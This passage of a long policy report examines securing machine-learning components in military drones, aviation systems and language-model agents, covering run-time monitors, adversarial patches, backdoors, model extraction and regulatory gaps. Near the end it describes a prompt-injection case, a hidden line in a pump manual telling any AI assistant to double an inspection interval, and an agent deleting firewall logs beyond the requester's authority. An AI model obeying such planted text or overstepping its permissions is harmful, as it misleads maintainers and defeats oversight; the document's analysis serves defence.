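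Civil standards for logs are less mature than those for signatures. The Aerospace Industries Association reported in December 2025 that ARINC 852, planned guidance on logging security events, had reached a first draft. Manufacturers and airlines have worked with an FAA research programme on using machine learning to find anomalies in aircraft logs. They identified ways to reduce false alarms, but the detailed reports are restricted. A security log might show an unauthorised login attempt, but it would show that the runway camera was wrong only if it also included the camera's outputs and an independent record of the aircraft's position.

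### Detectors and the cost of false alarms

A drone can also check for problems during flight. An input detector compares each new image with the training images and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. A drift detector looks for gradual changes over many images, such as the mix of labels becoming unusual.

Suppose 10% of the vehicles in an area are normally tanks. Among 400 vehicles, the classifier should report about 40 tanks, with a standard deviation of 6 if the sightings are independent. A count of 15 would be more than four standard deviations too low, so a drift detector would raise an alarm. The enemy might have painted yellow squares on the missing tanks or withdrawn them. The count alone does not show which happened, but the alarm gives an operator a reason to look at the images once the link returns.

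A detector needs an extremely low false alarm rate to be useful on an aircraft. Suppose the runway camera has an input detector that raises a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary images. At 10 frames a second, a 10-minute approach contains 6,000 frames, so the pilots would get about 6 false alarms per approach. If the errors were independent, only about one approach in 400 would have none. Pilots would soon learn to ignore the warning. To cut the rate to one false alarm in 1,000 approaches, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about one frame in 6 million.

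Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring three suspicious frames in a row, which would delay a real warning by only a fraction of a second. If errors in different frames were independent, this would produce about 6 false alarms in a million approaches. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch of glare that makes one frame look suspicious will probably do the same to the next two. Engineers therefore have to measure the false alarm rate on whole approaches rather than calculate it from single frames.

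An enemy can also attack the detector. The Department of Defense warns about opponents who feed an AI system junk data or use queries and inputs to make monitoring more expensive. An enemy facing a drone might put out dozens of strange but harmless objects, so that alarms fill the log or the operator switches the detector off before the painted tanks arrive.

### Run-time monitors and ASTM F3269

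A run-time monitor can limit the damage from an attack without recognising it as an attack. The standards body ASTM published an architecture for such monitors in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues written while the standard was still in ballot, traces the idea to the simplex architecture, proposed in 1998, in which a simple, well-tested controller protects a more capable but less trustworthy one.

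In ASTM's terms, the runway camera's model would be the complex function. An input manager checks the data the safety monitor relies on, such as the radio guidance signal. TheS monitor watches the camera's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both. If the monitor finds a problem, it disengages the complex function through a switch and starts a recovery function, which here could be an ordinary autopilot that follows radio guidance or makes the aircraft climb away.

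The safety monitor, the switch and the recovery function need the design assurance level required for the camera's function. If false guidance could be catastrophic, engineers would have to develop them to level A. The model could be supported by much less evidence, which is attractive because the draft industry standard for machine learning goes no higher than level C. The examples in ASTM's appendices include an autopilot based on machine learning and a neural network that controls a drone's flight. In the autopilot example, Nagarajan and colleagues describe the human pilot as a second backup who can take over if the automatic recovery also fails.

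**Setting the bounds.** The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work. On the 45-metre runway in the earlier example, a wheel leaves the surface if the airliner lands more than 18.5 metres off the centreline. If false guidance pushes the airliner sideways at 2 metres a second, and the system needs 3 seconds to switch and stop the movement, the airliner drifts another 6 metres. If the monitor acts at 10 metres, the airliner ends up 16 metres off the centreline, which leaves 2.5 metres for errors in the radio guidance and anything else.

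A panel pattern that shifted the camera's estimate by 20 metres would cross that bound and trigger the recovery. A pattern that shifted it by 9 metres might never trigger the recovery, but the wheels would still be on the runway. The monitor protects the aircraft in both cases without anyone having to predict the pattern.

If the monitor returned control to the camera as soon as the airliner was back within 10 metres, the same pattern would push the airliner out again. Nagarajan and colleagues warn designers about such frequent switching. The camera's designers could require the airliner to stay within 3 metres for 20 seconds first, or leave the camera off for the rest of the approach.

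Nagarajan and colleagues also explain how designers determine where the complex function may operate. Every operating point needs a monitor that can detect when the complex function misbehaves and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, designers must add it or forbid operation there. This monitor would not work for the runway camera at a dirt runway with no radio guidance, where an airline might want a camera most. The protection fails if an attacker forges the radio signal as well, or uses the infected laptop to alter the monitor.

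The architecture suits the drone classifier less well. An aircraft's position has a clear safe range, but "civilian vehicle" is a normal label even when it is wrong, so a simple bound can't detect the error. A monitor can still limit the drone's actions. The German Aerospace Center used one to end a cargo drone's flight if it left its permitted area. A similar monitor on an armed drone could block any attack outside a set area and time, whatever the classifier reported. This would protect a village outside the area, but the drone could still attack a misclassified bus inside it.

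ASTM intends the architecture to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with little change to the approval. This could shorten the 14 days of revalidation where the monitor covers the model's possible errors. It would not justify skipping tests of the drone classifier, because no monitor would catch its most dangerous errors. ASTM wrote the standard mainly for drones and says only that it may apply to parts of crewed aircraft, so the runway camera's manufacturer would need its regulator's agreement to use it.

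### When is it reasonable not to monitor?

The Department of Defense's exception to policy for unmonitored AI systems requires a documented justification, and authorising officials must judge whether that justification is sufficient.

The exception is easiest to defend for a missile that flies for four minutes without a radio. Nobody could receive an alarm or act on it, and a transmitter might reveal the missile's position. The programme can test the seeker before storage, check its software on a maintenance set and record what the model does in practice firings. The plan of action doesn't suit this case well because it requires a remedy and a date, and the missile will never get a radio. An official should instead set a date for reviewing the decision.

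The exception is much harder to defend for a drone that flies for six hours and comes home. Jamming prevents remote monitoring but not a local log, a version check at start-up or an inspection of sample images after landing. An official could reasonably excuse the drone from sending live data while jammed, but if it kept no record at all, a backdoor could work for months without anyone having the evidence to find it. A six-hour log of labels takes up 43 megabytes, so a shortage of memory is a weak justification for not keeping one.

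A good exception would therefore specify which kind of monitoring is missing, what replaces it, who reads the results and how long the system may operate between reviews, but the tailoring guide requires only a justification. The department expects its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the owners of each system to set standards for how often to monitor performance and what level of performance is acceptable, so an official may have little to compare a proposal with.

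### When an enemy recovers the drone

Anti-tamper measures are meant to prevent or slow the reverse engineering of captured equipment. The tailoring guide recommends that the intelligence community assess whether an AI system gives American forces a technical advantage. If it does, the programme should protect the system in line with the department's anti-tamper directive, 5200.47E, and its instruction on critical programme information. The guide also lists tamper resistance (control SR-9) for AI models at the design stage, but it does not describe a design that would protect a classifier's weights.

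Three common protections do different jobs.

| Protection | What it does for the drone | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Stops someone who removes the storage chip from reading the weights | Protect the weights if the enemy also recovers the key |
| Secure boot, which checks each program's signature before starting it | Stops the computer from starting altered software, for example after someone tampers with an unattended drone | Keep an unaltered model secret |
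| Anti-tamper hardware, such as a sensor that erases keys when someone opens the case | Makes it slower and riskier to extract the key or the weights | Stop the enemy from showing pictures to a computer that still works |

Encryption has a basic weakness here, because the drone has to decrypt the weights to use them. If the key is stored in the drone's hardware, an enemy may be able to turn the computer on and let it decrypt the model. The enemy could then show the model thousands of pictures, record the labels it gives and train a copy on them without seeing the weights.

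Before each mission, the ground crew could instead load the key into memory that loses its contents when the power fails. A drone that crashed and lost power would hold only an encrypted file. But a brief power fault in flight would also erase the key, and the drone would have to finish its mission without the classifier. That risk seems worth taking for a drone that can follow its planned route without the classifier, but not for a missile that needs its model to steer.

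Programmes should expect an enemy to capture a model eventually. Suppose an army with 60 drones flies 2,000 missions a year, loses a drone on 1% of them, and the enemy recovers a working computer from one lost drone in ten. Each mission then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the enemy a working computer. The chance of this happening at least once in the year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Because all 60 drones carry the same weights, one capture exposes the model on all of them.

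Giving each drone its own keys would stop the enemy from using one captured key to read the other drones' logs or impersonate them, but it wouldn't protect the model they share. Retraining a replacement on the same images may not help much either, since patterns that fool one model often fool similar ones. After a drone is captured, the army would do better to assume that the enemy can test its own camouflage against the classifier, and to have operators check more of the images labelled as harmless.

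Civil operators face a milder version of the problem. The FAA notes in its draft that parts containing sensitive software often return to an airline's stores or go up for sale, and it asks airlines to protect private keys and proprietary information when they retire an aircraft. An airline can erase the runway camera's keys and model before selling the unit. The army can't do this with a drone that has crashed behind enemy lines, so it has to decide before take-off what the drone will erase and what should trigger the erasure.

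## Attacks on machine learning and the tests that are missing

An army that expects to lose a drone needs to know how often an enemy could use a painted pattern to fool its onboard classifier. Researchers have started to measure this with printed patterns and overhead cameras. Some found that the patterns greatly reduced the classifier's confidence, while others found no detectable effect. Much of the difference comes from how they ran and scored their tests, and official guidance contains little on how to run or score them.

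### Printed patterns seen from above

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patterns on real cars. They retrained YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on overhead pictures of cars, then used their full access to the model to design each pattern against it. One pattern measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and covered much of a car's roof. Another was three long strips on the ground around the car.

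The researchers first pasted the patterns into images digitally. The detector's mean average precision, a summary score that falls when it misses cars or reports false ones, dropped from 56% on clean images to 6% with the roof pattern. A random pattern in the same place cut the score to 20%, so it accounts for about 36 of the 50 points lost, and the attacker's design accounts for the other 14.

Woo and Lee then printed the patterns on coated paper and recorded 7,351 frames of cars, some from a height of about 40 metres and some from a drone at about 60 metres. With the printed roof pattern, the detector's average confidence that it was seeing an object fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. The ground strips had reduced confidence more in the digital test, but the roof pattern worked better outdoors, which Woo and Lee attribute to it being consistently visible.

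This is a large physical effect, but a fall in average confidence does not show how many cars the detector missed, since a car can lose half its score and stay above the reporting threshold. The frames with and without the pattern were also recorded separately, so small differences in light or camera position could have contributed to the fall.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, worked mostly in simulation. They placed a two-metre decal on the roofs of simulated vehicles and tested it against several kinds of model. They also restricted the decal to the colours one printer could reproduce, which they measured by printing and scanning a 216-colour chart. The restriction weakened the attack on some models and strengthened it on others, so a programme cannot rely on printers' limited colour range for protection.

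One of the models the decal was designed to attack was SegFormer-B0, which marks the pixels that belong to a vehicle. With the camera almost directly overhead, the attack succeeded on 69% of vehicle images from 19 to 30 metres up, but on only 3.6% from 50 to 63 metres. The success rate also fell with the camera's angle, from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The time of day mattered less. Height matters because the camera records less detail from further away. When each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide, and its finer detail blurs together.

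The decal had little effect on detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle. On four detectors, it never outperformed a control decal of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points.

Shrestha and colleagues physically tested the printed decal on two die-cast model vehicles, taking 24 pairs of photographs, each with one photograph with the decal and one without. In 21 pairs, the camera's distance corresponded to a height within the simulated range, and the attack failed in all 21. This gives an upper limit of 13.3% on the success rate at 95% confidence, which does not exclude the 12.1% found in simulation. The limit may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven independent poses, and zero successes in seven trials would give a limit of about 35%. The attack succeeded once at closer range, in a pair that the researchers had excluded because of its distance.

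The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Woo and Lee designed their patterns for one older detector and measured the drop in its confidence, while Shrestha and colleagues counted the vehicles that detectors missed and subtracted the effect of a control. In Shrestha and colleagues' detector tests, the control accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the raw success rate. Woo and Lee's random pattern accounted for about 72% of the lost precision in their digital test, which fits that range. Shrestha and colleagues also review earlier physical experiments with conflicting results on how well printed patterns work from the air.

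The evidence suggests that painted patterns are a real danger to the drone classifier at low altitude and a smaller one at high altitude. That evidence applies poorly to the runway camera, which looks forward at a shallow angle as it approaches the runway, so the camera's manufacturer would have to run its own tests.

### Backdoors and stolen models

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated a backdoor much like the yellow square in the drone example. They trained a road-sign detector on images in which stop signs with a small yellow square were labelled as speed-limit signs. The detector misread more than 90% of stop signs with the square, while its accuracy on ordinary signs stayed close to a clean model's. It also misread a real stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it.

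The researchers controlled the whole training process, which makes a backdoor easier to plant. An enemy who secretly adds 200 images to a set of 400,000 controls only 0.05% of the data. But a plain square probably stays recognisable from farther away than a finely detailed pattern, so flying higher may protect a drone less against a backdoor than against evasion.

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) reported making a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30. They sent the service other pictures and trained the copy on its answers, so they did not need the service's own training images. An enemy with a working drone could copy its model in the same way without paying for queries.

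Shrestha and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a stolen model would help someone design a pattern. They made one decal for each of two segmentation models and tried both decals on both models. On the first model, its own decal succeeded 15.2 percentage points more often than a control, and the other decal 6.0 points more often. On the second model, the figures were 5.6 and 3.2 points. A decal was therefore roughly twice as effective on the model it was made for. Each figure comes from a single run in simulation, so the exact ratio means little, but the difference supports the case for using the drone's labels more cautiously after a capture.

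DARPA, the Department of Defense's research agency, has funded better ways to measure such attacks. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, produced public tools for testers. They include Armory, a platform for testing attacks and defences under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns in public places. In 2025 DARPA started SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to develop a red team that can attack military AI systems in realistic conditions. A drone programme could use this work to find out how easily its classifier can be fooled, but would still have to decide how much error to accept.

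### Twenty-three threats and one general remedy

The Department of Defense's AI tailoring guide lists 23 threats to deployed AI and responds to them with one paragraph about securing the environment in which the system runs. The threats come mainly from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the research organisation MITRE. Some entries are not attacks themselves, such as "Physical Environment Access", which is a way of gaining access, and "Verify Attack", in which attackers check that their attack works.

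The table below sorts the 23 into five groups and matches each with the most relevant controls that the department recommends for deployed systems.

| Kind of threat | Number | Examples | Most relevant controls | What the controls leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to reach the model | 4 | Query interface, physical environment | Access enforcement (AC-3), boundary protection (SC-7) | Anyone can change the scene in front of a camera |
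| Preparation | 5 | Identifying the type of model, training a substitute | System monitoring (SI-4) | Attackers can do most of this on their own computers |
| Theft of information | 5 | Extraction, inferring what was in the training data | Encryption of stored data (SC-28(1)), tainting, which marks data so that its owner can trace a leak (SI-20) | A captured model still answers queries |
| Wrong, slow or costly outputs | 5 | Evasion, junk data, denial of service | Input validation (SI-10), denial-of-service protection (SC-5) | No limit on errors under attack |
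| Weak configuration or access control | 4 | Misconfiguration, broken authentication | Configuration settings (CM-6), user authentication (IA-2) | Little; these are ordinary security problems |

Input validation was designed to catch malformed data, such as a corrupt file or a number outside the permitted range. It would miss an evasion attack that uses a tank painted to fool the classifier, because a photograph of the tank has the right format, size and range of colours.

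The department's separate monitoring list has three threats and five controls. The threats are evasion, junk data and "cost harvesting" (making the system expensive to run). One of the controls, vulnerability scanning, would not detect paint that misleads the classifier. Another, trend analysis, could reveal that the classifier had suddenly started reporting far fewer tanks. But the department assigns trend analysis only to the infrastructure layer, so a team that followed the list literally would look for trends in the computer's security and not in the model's labels.

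The controls for the development stage are better. They include developer testing and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system. The department assigns both to the model and the infrastructure layer, and adds threat modelling for the model. A cybersecurity team could cite these controls to justify testing the classifier with printed patterns. However, the deployment list includes neither type of testing, although an enemy may not invent a new pattern until the drone is in service.

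The department clearly describes poisoning, including backdoors, among its development threats. It recommends securing the training environment and monitoring training so that the model learns from the correct data. This should stop an intruder from swapping images, but not a genuine supplier from delivering doctored ones. The department also recommends provenance records for models, but its design-stage list assigns testing and analysis of suppliers only to the infrastructure layer.

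Some programmes may have better tests than these lists suggest. The department tells system owners and data scientists to use the AI scanning tools in its Joint Engineering and Test Enterprise Portal. But even with a good tool, programmes need a rule for deciding which results are acceptable.

### Why a pass mark is hard to write

Engineers can derive a pass mark for ordinary errors. Pai (2025) does this in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. A missing or false warning would be a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai divides that allowance among the parts of the system and concludes that the vision component may miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

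The model gets 12 images in which to find each sign, and the component confirms the sign if the model finds it in at least six. The component therefore fails if the model misses the sign in seven or more images. If the model misses each image with probability *p*, and the misses are independent:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. When *p* is 0.1, the result is about 0.5 in 10,000, which is within the allowance of 2 in 10,000. It reaches that limit when *p* is 0.124. Pai therefore requires the model to miss no more than 10% of individual images. By his calculation, confirming that a model generalises well enough would take at least 26,393 independent images.

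Pai acknowledges that images from a video are not independent, so he uses the formula only to set the requirement, not to check whether a model meets it. He also leaves robustness for later work and assumes that nothing adversarial enters during image processing.

If an attacker alters a sign so that the model misses it in half the images, the same formula gives a 39% chance of missing the sign altogether, nearly 2,000 times the limit. The average across all signs would fall back within the limit if attackers altered only one sign in 3,000, but they can raise that rate at any time.

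A pass mark for attacks has to specify the attack, including its distance, because distance alone can decide the result. In the altitude test by Shrestha and colleagues, the attack succeeded on about 63 of 238 vehicle images (26%), but above 40 metres it succeeded on only about 6 of 115 (5%). If the pass mark allowed attacks to succeed on at most 10% of images, the same model and decal would fail the full test but pass a test run only above 40 metres.

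The choice of control also affects how much of the success is attributed to the attack. Over the full simulated test set, the printable decal succeeded 12.7% of the time against SegFormer-B0, while a plain grey square of the same size succeeded 8.2% of the time. Measured against the grey square, the decal's design added 4.5 percentage points. An ordinary printed design had almost no effect, so a tester who used that as the control would attribute nearly all of the 12.7% to the attacker's design.

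Testers also have to choose what to measure, because two measures can rank the same attacks differently. Woo and Lee trained one roof pattern with simulated weather and another without. The pattern trained with weather left the detector with lower precision, 4.1% compared with 6.0%, so it was the stronger attack by that measure. But it reduced the detector's confidence by only 54%, compared with 73% for the other pattern. Woo and Lee concluded from the confidence scores that simulated weather did not help.

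The tester's skill may be the hardest condition to write into a standard. The first decal that Shrestha and colleagues designed for one of their models succeeded on 0.5% of images, about the same as a control. A less careful team might have reported that the model was immune, but these researchers noticed that the optimisation was going wrong, fixed their method and reached 5.9% on the same model.

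An attack's success also depends heavily on what the attacker knows in advance. In a test on 24 images, one printable decal designed for all vehicles succeeded on 42% of the images, while decals designed separately for each image succeeded on all 24. Shrestha and colleagues treat the perfect score as an upper bound because attackers can rarely predict the exact image a drone will take. A standard would still have to specify how much the attacker is assumed to know.

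### What a mathematical certificate can prove

Tests reveal only the weaknesses that testers look for. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the model's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a proof that works with large neural networks. The computer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common label. The certificate is:

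R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

R is the certified radius, meaning that any change smaller than R leaves the reported label the same. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB is the probability that it gets the second most common label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

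Suppose σ is 0.25, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so R is about 0.58. If an attacker spread a change of that size evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, each value would move by about 0.0015, less than half a brightness step in an ordinary digital picture.

A painted pattern makes a much larger change in a smaller area. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 values, because each pixel has one each for red, green and blue. Changing every value from 0 to 1 moves the image by √7,500, or about 87, which is 150 times the certified radius. The certificate would not cover even a single pixel turned from black to white, which moves the image by √3, or about 1.7.

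More noise gives a larger radius, but a radius of 87 with the same probabilities would require a σ of about 37. The full range from black to white is only 1, so that much noise would completely hide the picture.

The calculation is also demanding for a small computer. To show with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 99%, the drone would have to classify about 690 noisy copies of each image and give them all the same label. At ten images a second, that is nearly 7,000 classifications a second.

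A certificate also proves only that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If a backdoored classifier confidently labels a tank marked with a yellow square as a civilian vehicle, the computer could certify the wrong label.

Researchers have developed other certificates specifically for patches. Some methods cover different parts of an image in turn and check whether the label stays the same. These suit painted patterns better, but the guarantee holds only up to a stated patch size. Covering a decal that fills a vehicle's roof may also hide most of the vehicle. A regulator could still ask what share of test images a model labels correctly with a guarantee against any patch up to the stated size.

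### What each document requires

The rules and guidance discussed so far name most attacks on learned components, but few require a test for a particular attack. None of the documents in the table below sets a numerical limit on how often an attack may succeed.

| Attack | Documents that name it | Tests | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | NIST taxonomy, US tailoring guide, EASA concept paper, European Defence Agency annex, EU AI Act, section 1513 of the US defence act for 2026 | EASA suggests a test for triggers; the US guide recommends penetration testing in general | None |
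| Evasion | NIST taxonomy, US tailoring guide, EASA concept paper, European Defence Agency annex, EU AI Act; Directive 3000.09 covers it as "adversarial attacks and spoofing" | Directive 3000.09 requires tests against realistic countermeasures; EASA and the European Defence Agency recommend robustness tests | None |
| Extraction | NIST taxonomy, US tailoring guide, section 1512 of the US defence act; EASA and the European Defence Agency include it under oracle attacks | No specific test; the policy required by section 1512 must contain testing standards | None |
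| Supply-chain compromise | NIST taxonomy, US tailoring guide, Australian supply-chain guidance, Directive 3000.09, section 1512 | Signature checks and software scans, neither of which would find a backdoor that was there before signing | A valid signature for the file; none for what the model learned |

Evasion is the best-covered attack because the binding Directive 3000.09 requires testers to consider an enemy who adapts. Civil aviation has no binding equivalent, because EASA's suggestions are optional.

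Extraction has the weakest coverage, although a test would be fairly simple to describe. A programme could give an independent team a working drone and measure how long they take to read the weights or train a copy that agrees with the original on 90% of images. It could then require the drone to resist for a set number of days. Commanders could at least use that number to estimate how soon after a capture the enemy might have better camouflage.

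### Should each programme set its own limit?

The Department of Defense lets each of its organisations set its own tolerance for risk from AI. The European Defence Agency similarly advises developers to adapt their measures to the context. It gives the example of image recognition, where an error in one frame of a video may do no harm, but an error in the only picture taken could make the final answer wrong.

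If regulators wrote a universal pass mark into a rule, it would be too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. A drone that watches a vehicle for 20 seconds at ten images a second has 200 chances to recognise it, whereas a missile may have only a few. A system with an independent run-time monitor may be able to tolerate a weaker model. The pass mark could also soon be out of date as attackers improved.

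The objection is that the people who choose the limit often have a stake in the result. Suppose the drone classifier correctly labels only 40% of vehicles that carry camouflage patterns. If its programme is a year late, managers could set the requirement at 35% so that it passes. Another programme could require 80% but test only from high altitude, where the patterns have little effect. An authorising official who compared the two requirements would learn little about which classifier was safer.

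Different systems need different limits, but the department could standardise the method of measurement and let each programme choose its limit, in writing, before testing begins. The standard would cover the size of the patterns, the range of distances, the control, the testers' access to the model and the time they have to attack it. A programme could depart from the standard if it explained why.

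For the drone, a suitable rule might give testers a copy of the weights and two weeks to design patterns no larger than a vehicle's roof. The classifier could mislabel no more than 10% of the vehicles carrying these patterns from heights of 20 to 60 metres, with a separate result for each height band. If it labelled 29 independent vehicles correctly in a row, testers could conclude with 95% confidence that it met the limit. But a classifier that is right 94% of the time on ordinary images has only a 17% chance of labelling all 29 correctly, even if the patterns have no effect. A fairer test would allow a few mistakes and need well over 100 vehicles in each band, so the programme should budget for it before the contractor starts training the model.

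## Language models and agents on military and aviation networks

Testers can measure how often a painted pattern fools the drone classifier because the classifier does one task and has four possible answers. Armed forces now also use language models, and a single model can summarise a maintenance log, write a computer program or draft an order. Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text to predict what comes next, then train it to follow instructions.

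An agent is a language model connected to software tools. It might search a database, send an email or change a record, then use the result to choose its next step.

### Why the existing rules fit them poorly

The runway camera's manufacturer can list the conditions in which the camera must work, such as visibility and sun angle, but nobody can write a comparable list for questions in ordinary language. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but engineers still can't divide the meaningful ones into categories and test each. Engineers also expect aviation software to give repeatable results. However, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cybersecurity agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, says that an agent may act differently on identical instructions.

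Suppliers of language models are also harder to check. A contractor can hand over the 400,000 images behind a drone classifier, but a company that sells a general-purpose language model is unlikely to hand over all its training text. The military may also come to depend on one company. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael calling the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. Anthropic had wanted contract terms restricting mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Department of Defense refused, designated the company a supply chain risk and began replacing its models. Anthropic and the department are now in court. By 10 September, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Vincent reports no tampering with the models, so a "supply chain risk"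 in this legal sense need not involve a backdoor.

Language models also change quickly. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered a schedule that would put the latest models into service within 30 days of public release. If testers check 3,000 of a new model's answers to maintenance questions and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar questions is below about 1 in 1,000. At five minutes per answer, this takes 250 hours, which two people could finish in a month. The 30-day target therefore leaves time to test one use reasonably well, but not everything that three million people might ask.

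An agent's mistakes can also take effect before anyone sees them. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples, an organisation lets an agent install security patches and gives it broad permission to change files. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, although the insider's do not.

### What the US military has deployed

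The department's main platform for unclassified work is GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. All three have approval for Impact Level 5, which includes sensitive but unclassified information. MeriTalk reports that the platform has more than 1.7 million users in total. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the department intends ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

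ChatGPT took much longer than 30 days to become available. The War Department announced it in February in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In mid-June, OpenAI still planned to launch it in July, but it went live at the end of August "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). A supplier's first product probably takes longer to approve than a new version of an existing one, so later updates may be faster.

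The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret information, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label. According to Breaking Defense (2026), some companies were already on contract when the department announced the agreements, while others were still settling details. The list therefore doesn't prove that all eight companies' models were running. Some clearly were by September, when Michael described users of Maven, a Palantir system, comparing ChatGPT with Grok.

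It is harder to tell how many agents the military has. When the department announced the eight agreements, it claimed that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands" on GenAI.mil in five months. At the end of June, its chief AI officer put the number of custom agents at more than 100,000 (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Yet in September an official told Vincent that GenAI.mil had no programming interface and that he could not build agents on it. The totals may include saved chatbots with a few standing instructions, which are much less dangerous than agents that can change records. Reviewing 100,000 agents for one hour each would occupy 50 people for a year, so the department needs to know which ones have powerful tools.

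Army Cyber Command is developing agents to run and defend the Army's part of the military network, and to attack other networks. Its commander said on 12 October that a human was safeguarding all of this work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command plans to give agents more independence as they prove reliable. The January strategy also includes a project to develop agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

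### Rules for generative AI

The Department of Defense's AI tailoring guide covers language models as well as classifiers, and both go through the short Assess Only review. The department tells programmes to use the guide alongside two memos from its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), one giving interim guidance on using generative AI and the other setting out guardrails for it.

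The guide recommends checking whether a system's outputs are sensitive enough to put the system in a higher security category. This check matters particularly for language models, which might, for example, combine 50 unclassified delivery schedules into a summary that reveals when a squadron will deploy. The department recommends repeating the check at least every time an official reauthorises the system, but that could be too late for a model that a supplier replaces every few months.

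The January strategy, by contrast, lists authorisations to operate, testing and certification among the areas where staff must remove "blockers". It also sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Much of the authorisation procedure comes from department policy, so the board may be able to waive parts of it. The board cannot waive the U.S. Congress's order in section 1512 to produce an AI security policy, but it might be able to waive requirements that the department puts in that policy.

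In October the department issued standard contract terms on the accuracy and political neutrality of language models. The terms do not cover security, but they let buyers ask about a model's training, evaluations and safeguards. Suppliers have 15 business days to answer a notice about an output that seems to break the terms, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Three weeks would be a long time to wait for an explanation if a maintenance assistant gave mechanics a false inspection interval.

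Separate guidance governs the use of AI to write military software. It took effect on 8 September, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

In 2024, NIST published SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, for companies that build these models. It adds AI practices, such as checking training data for poisoning and protecting a model's weights, to NIST's general framework for secure software development. A buyer could ask a supplier which of these practices it follows. The document does not cover deploying or operating AI systems, so it gives little help with the inputs a model receives in service.

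In civil aviation, EASA's first proposal on trustworthy AI leaves generative models for a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A company wanting to put a language model in a cockpit would have to work out much of the required evidence with the regulator case by case.

### A maintenance manual with a hidden instruction

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a language model reads. The model receives its operator's rules, the user's question and any documents as one stretch of text, and has no reliable way to separate instructions from information.

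Suppose a military hangar runs a language model on a network with no outside connection. The model finds procedures in thousands of pages of manuals and can open and close work orders. An attacker with access to a supplier's publishing system adds a line to the manual for a hydraulic pump, in white letters on a white page. The line instructs any AI assistant to give the pump's inspection interval as 600 flying hours instead of the correct 300.

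A clerk scans the new manual for malware and carries it into the hangar on a drive. The scan finds nothing, because the line the attacker added is ordinary text. The digital signature is valid, because the supplier signed the file after the attacker changed it. When a mechanic asks about the pump, the assistant gives the inspection interval as 600 hours instead of 300. On an aircraft that flies 30 hours a month, the time between inspections grows from 10 months to 20.

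If the attacker had changed the printed number instead, a mechanic who knew the pump might have noticed, but the hidden line doesn't show on the page. A hidden line in the pump manual could also cause false answers about other equipment, such as the brakes.

How much the hangar's air gap helps depends on what the hidden line asks for.

| Hidden instruction | Effect of isolation | A protection that would help |
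|---|---|---|
| Send maintenance records to an outside website | Blocks it, if no path out exists | No network tools for the assistant |
| Copy records into a report that staff will later take out on a drive | Delays the theft | A check of outgoing files |
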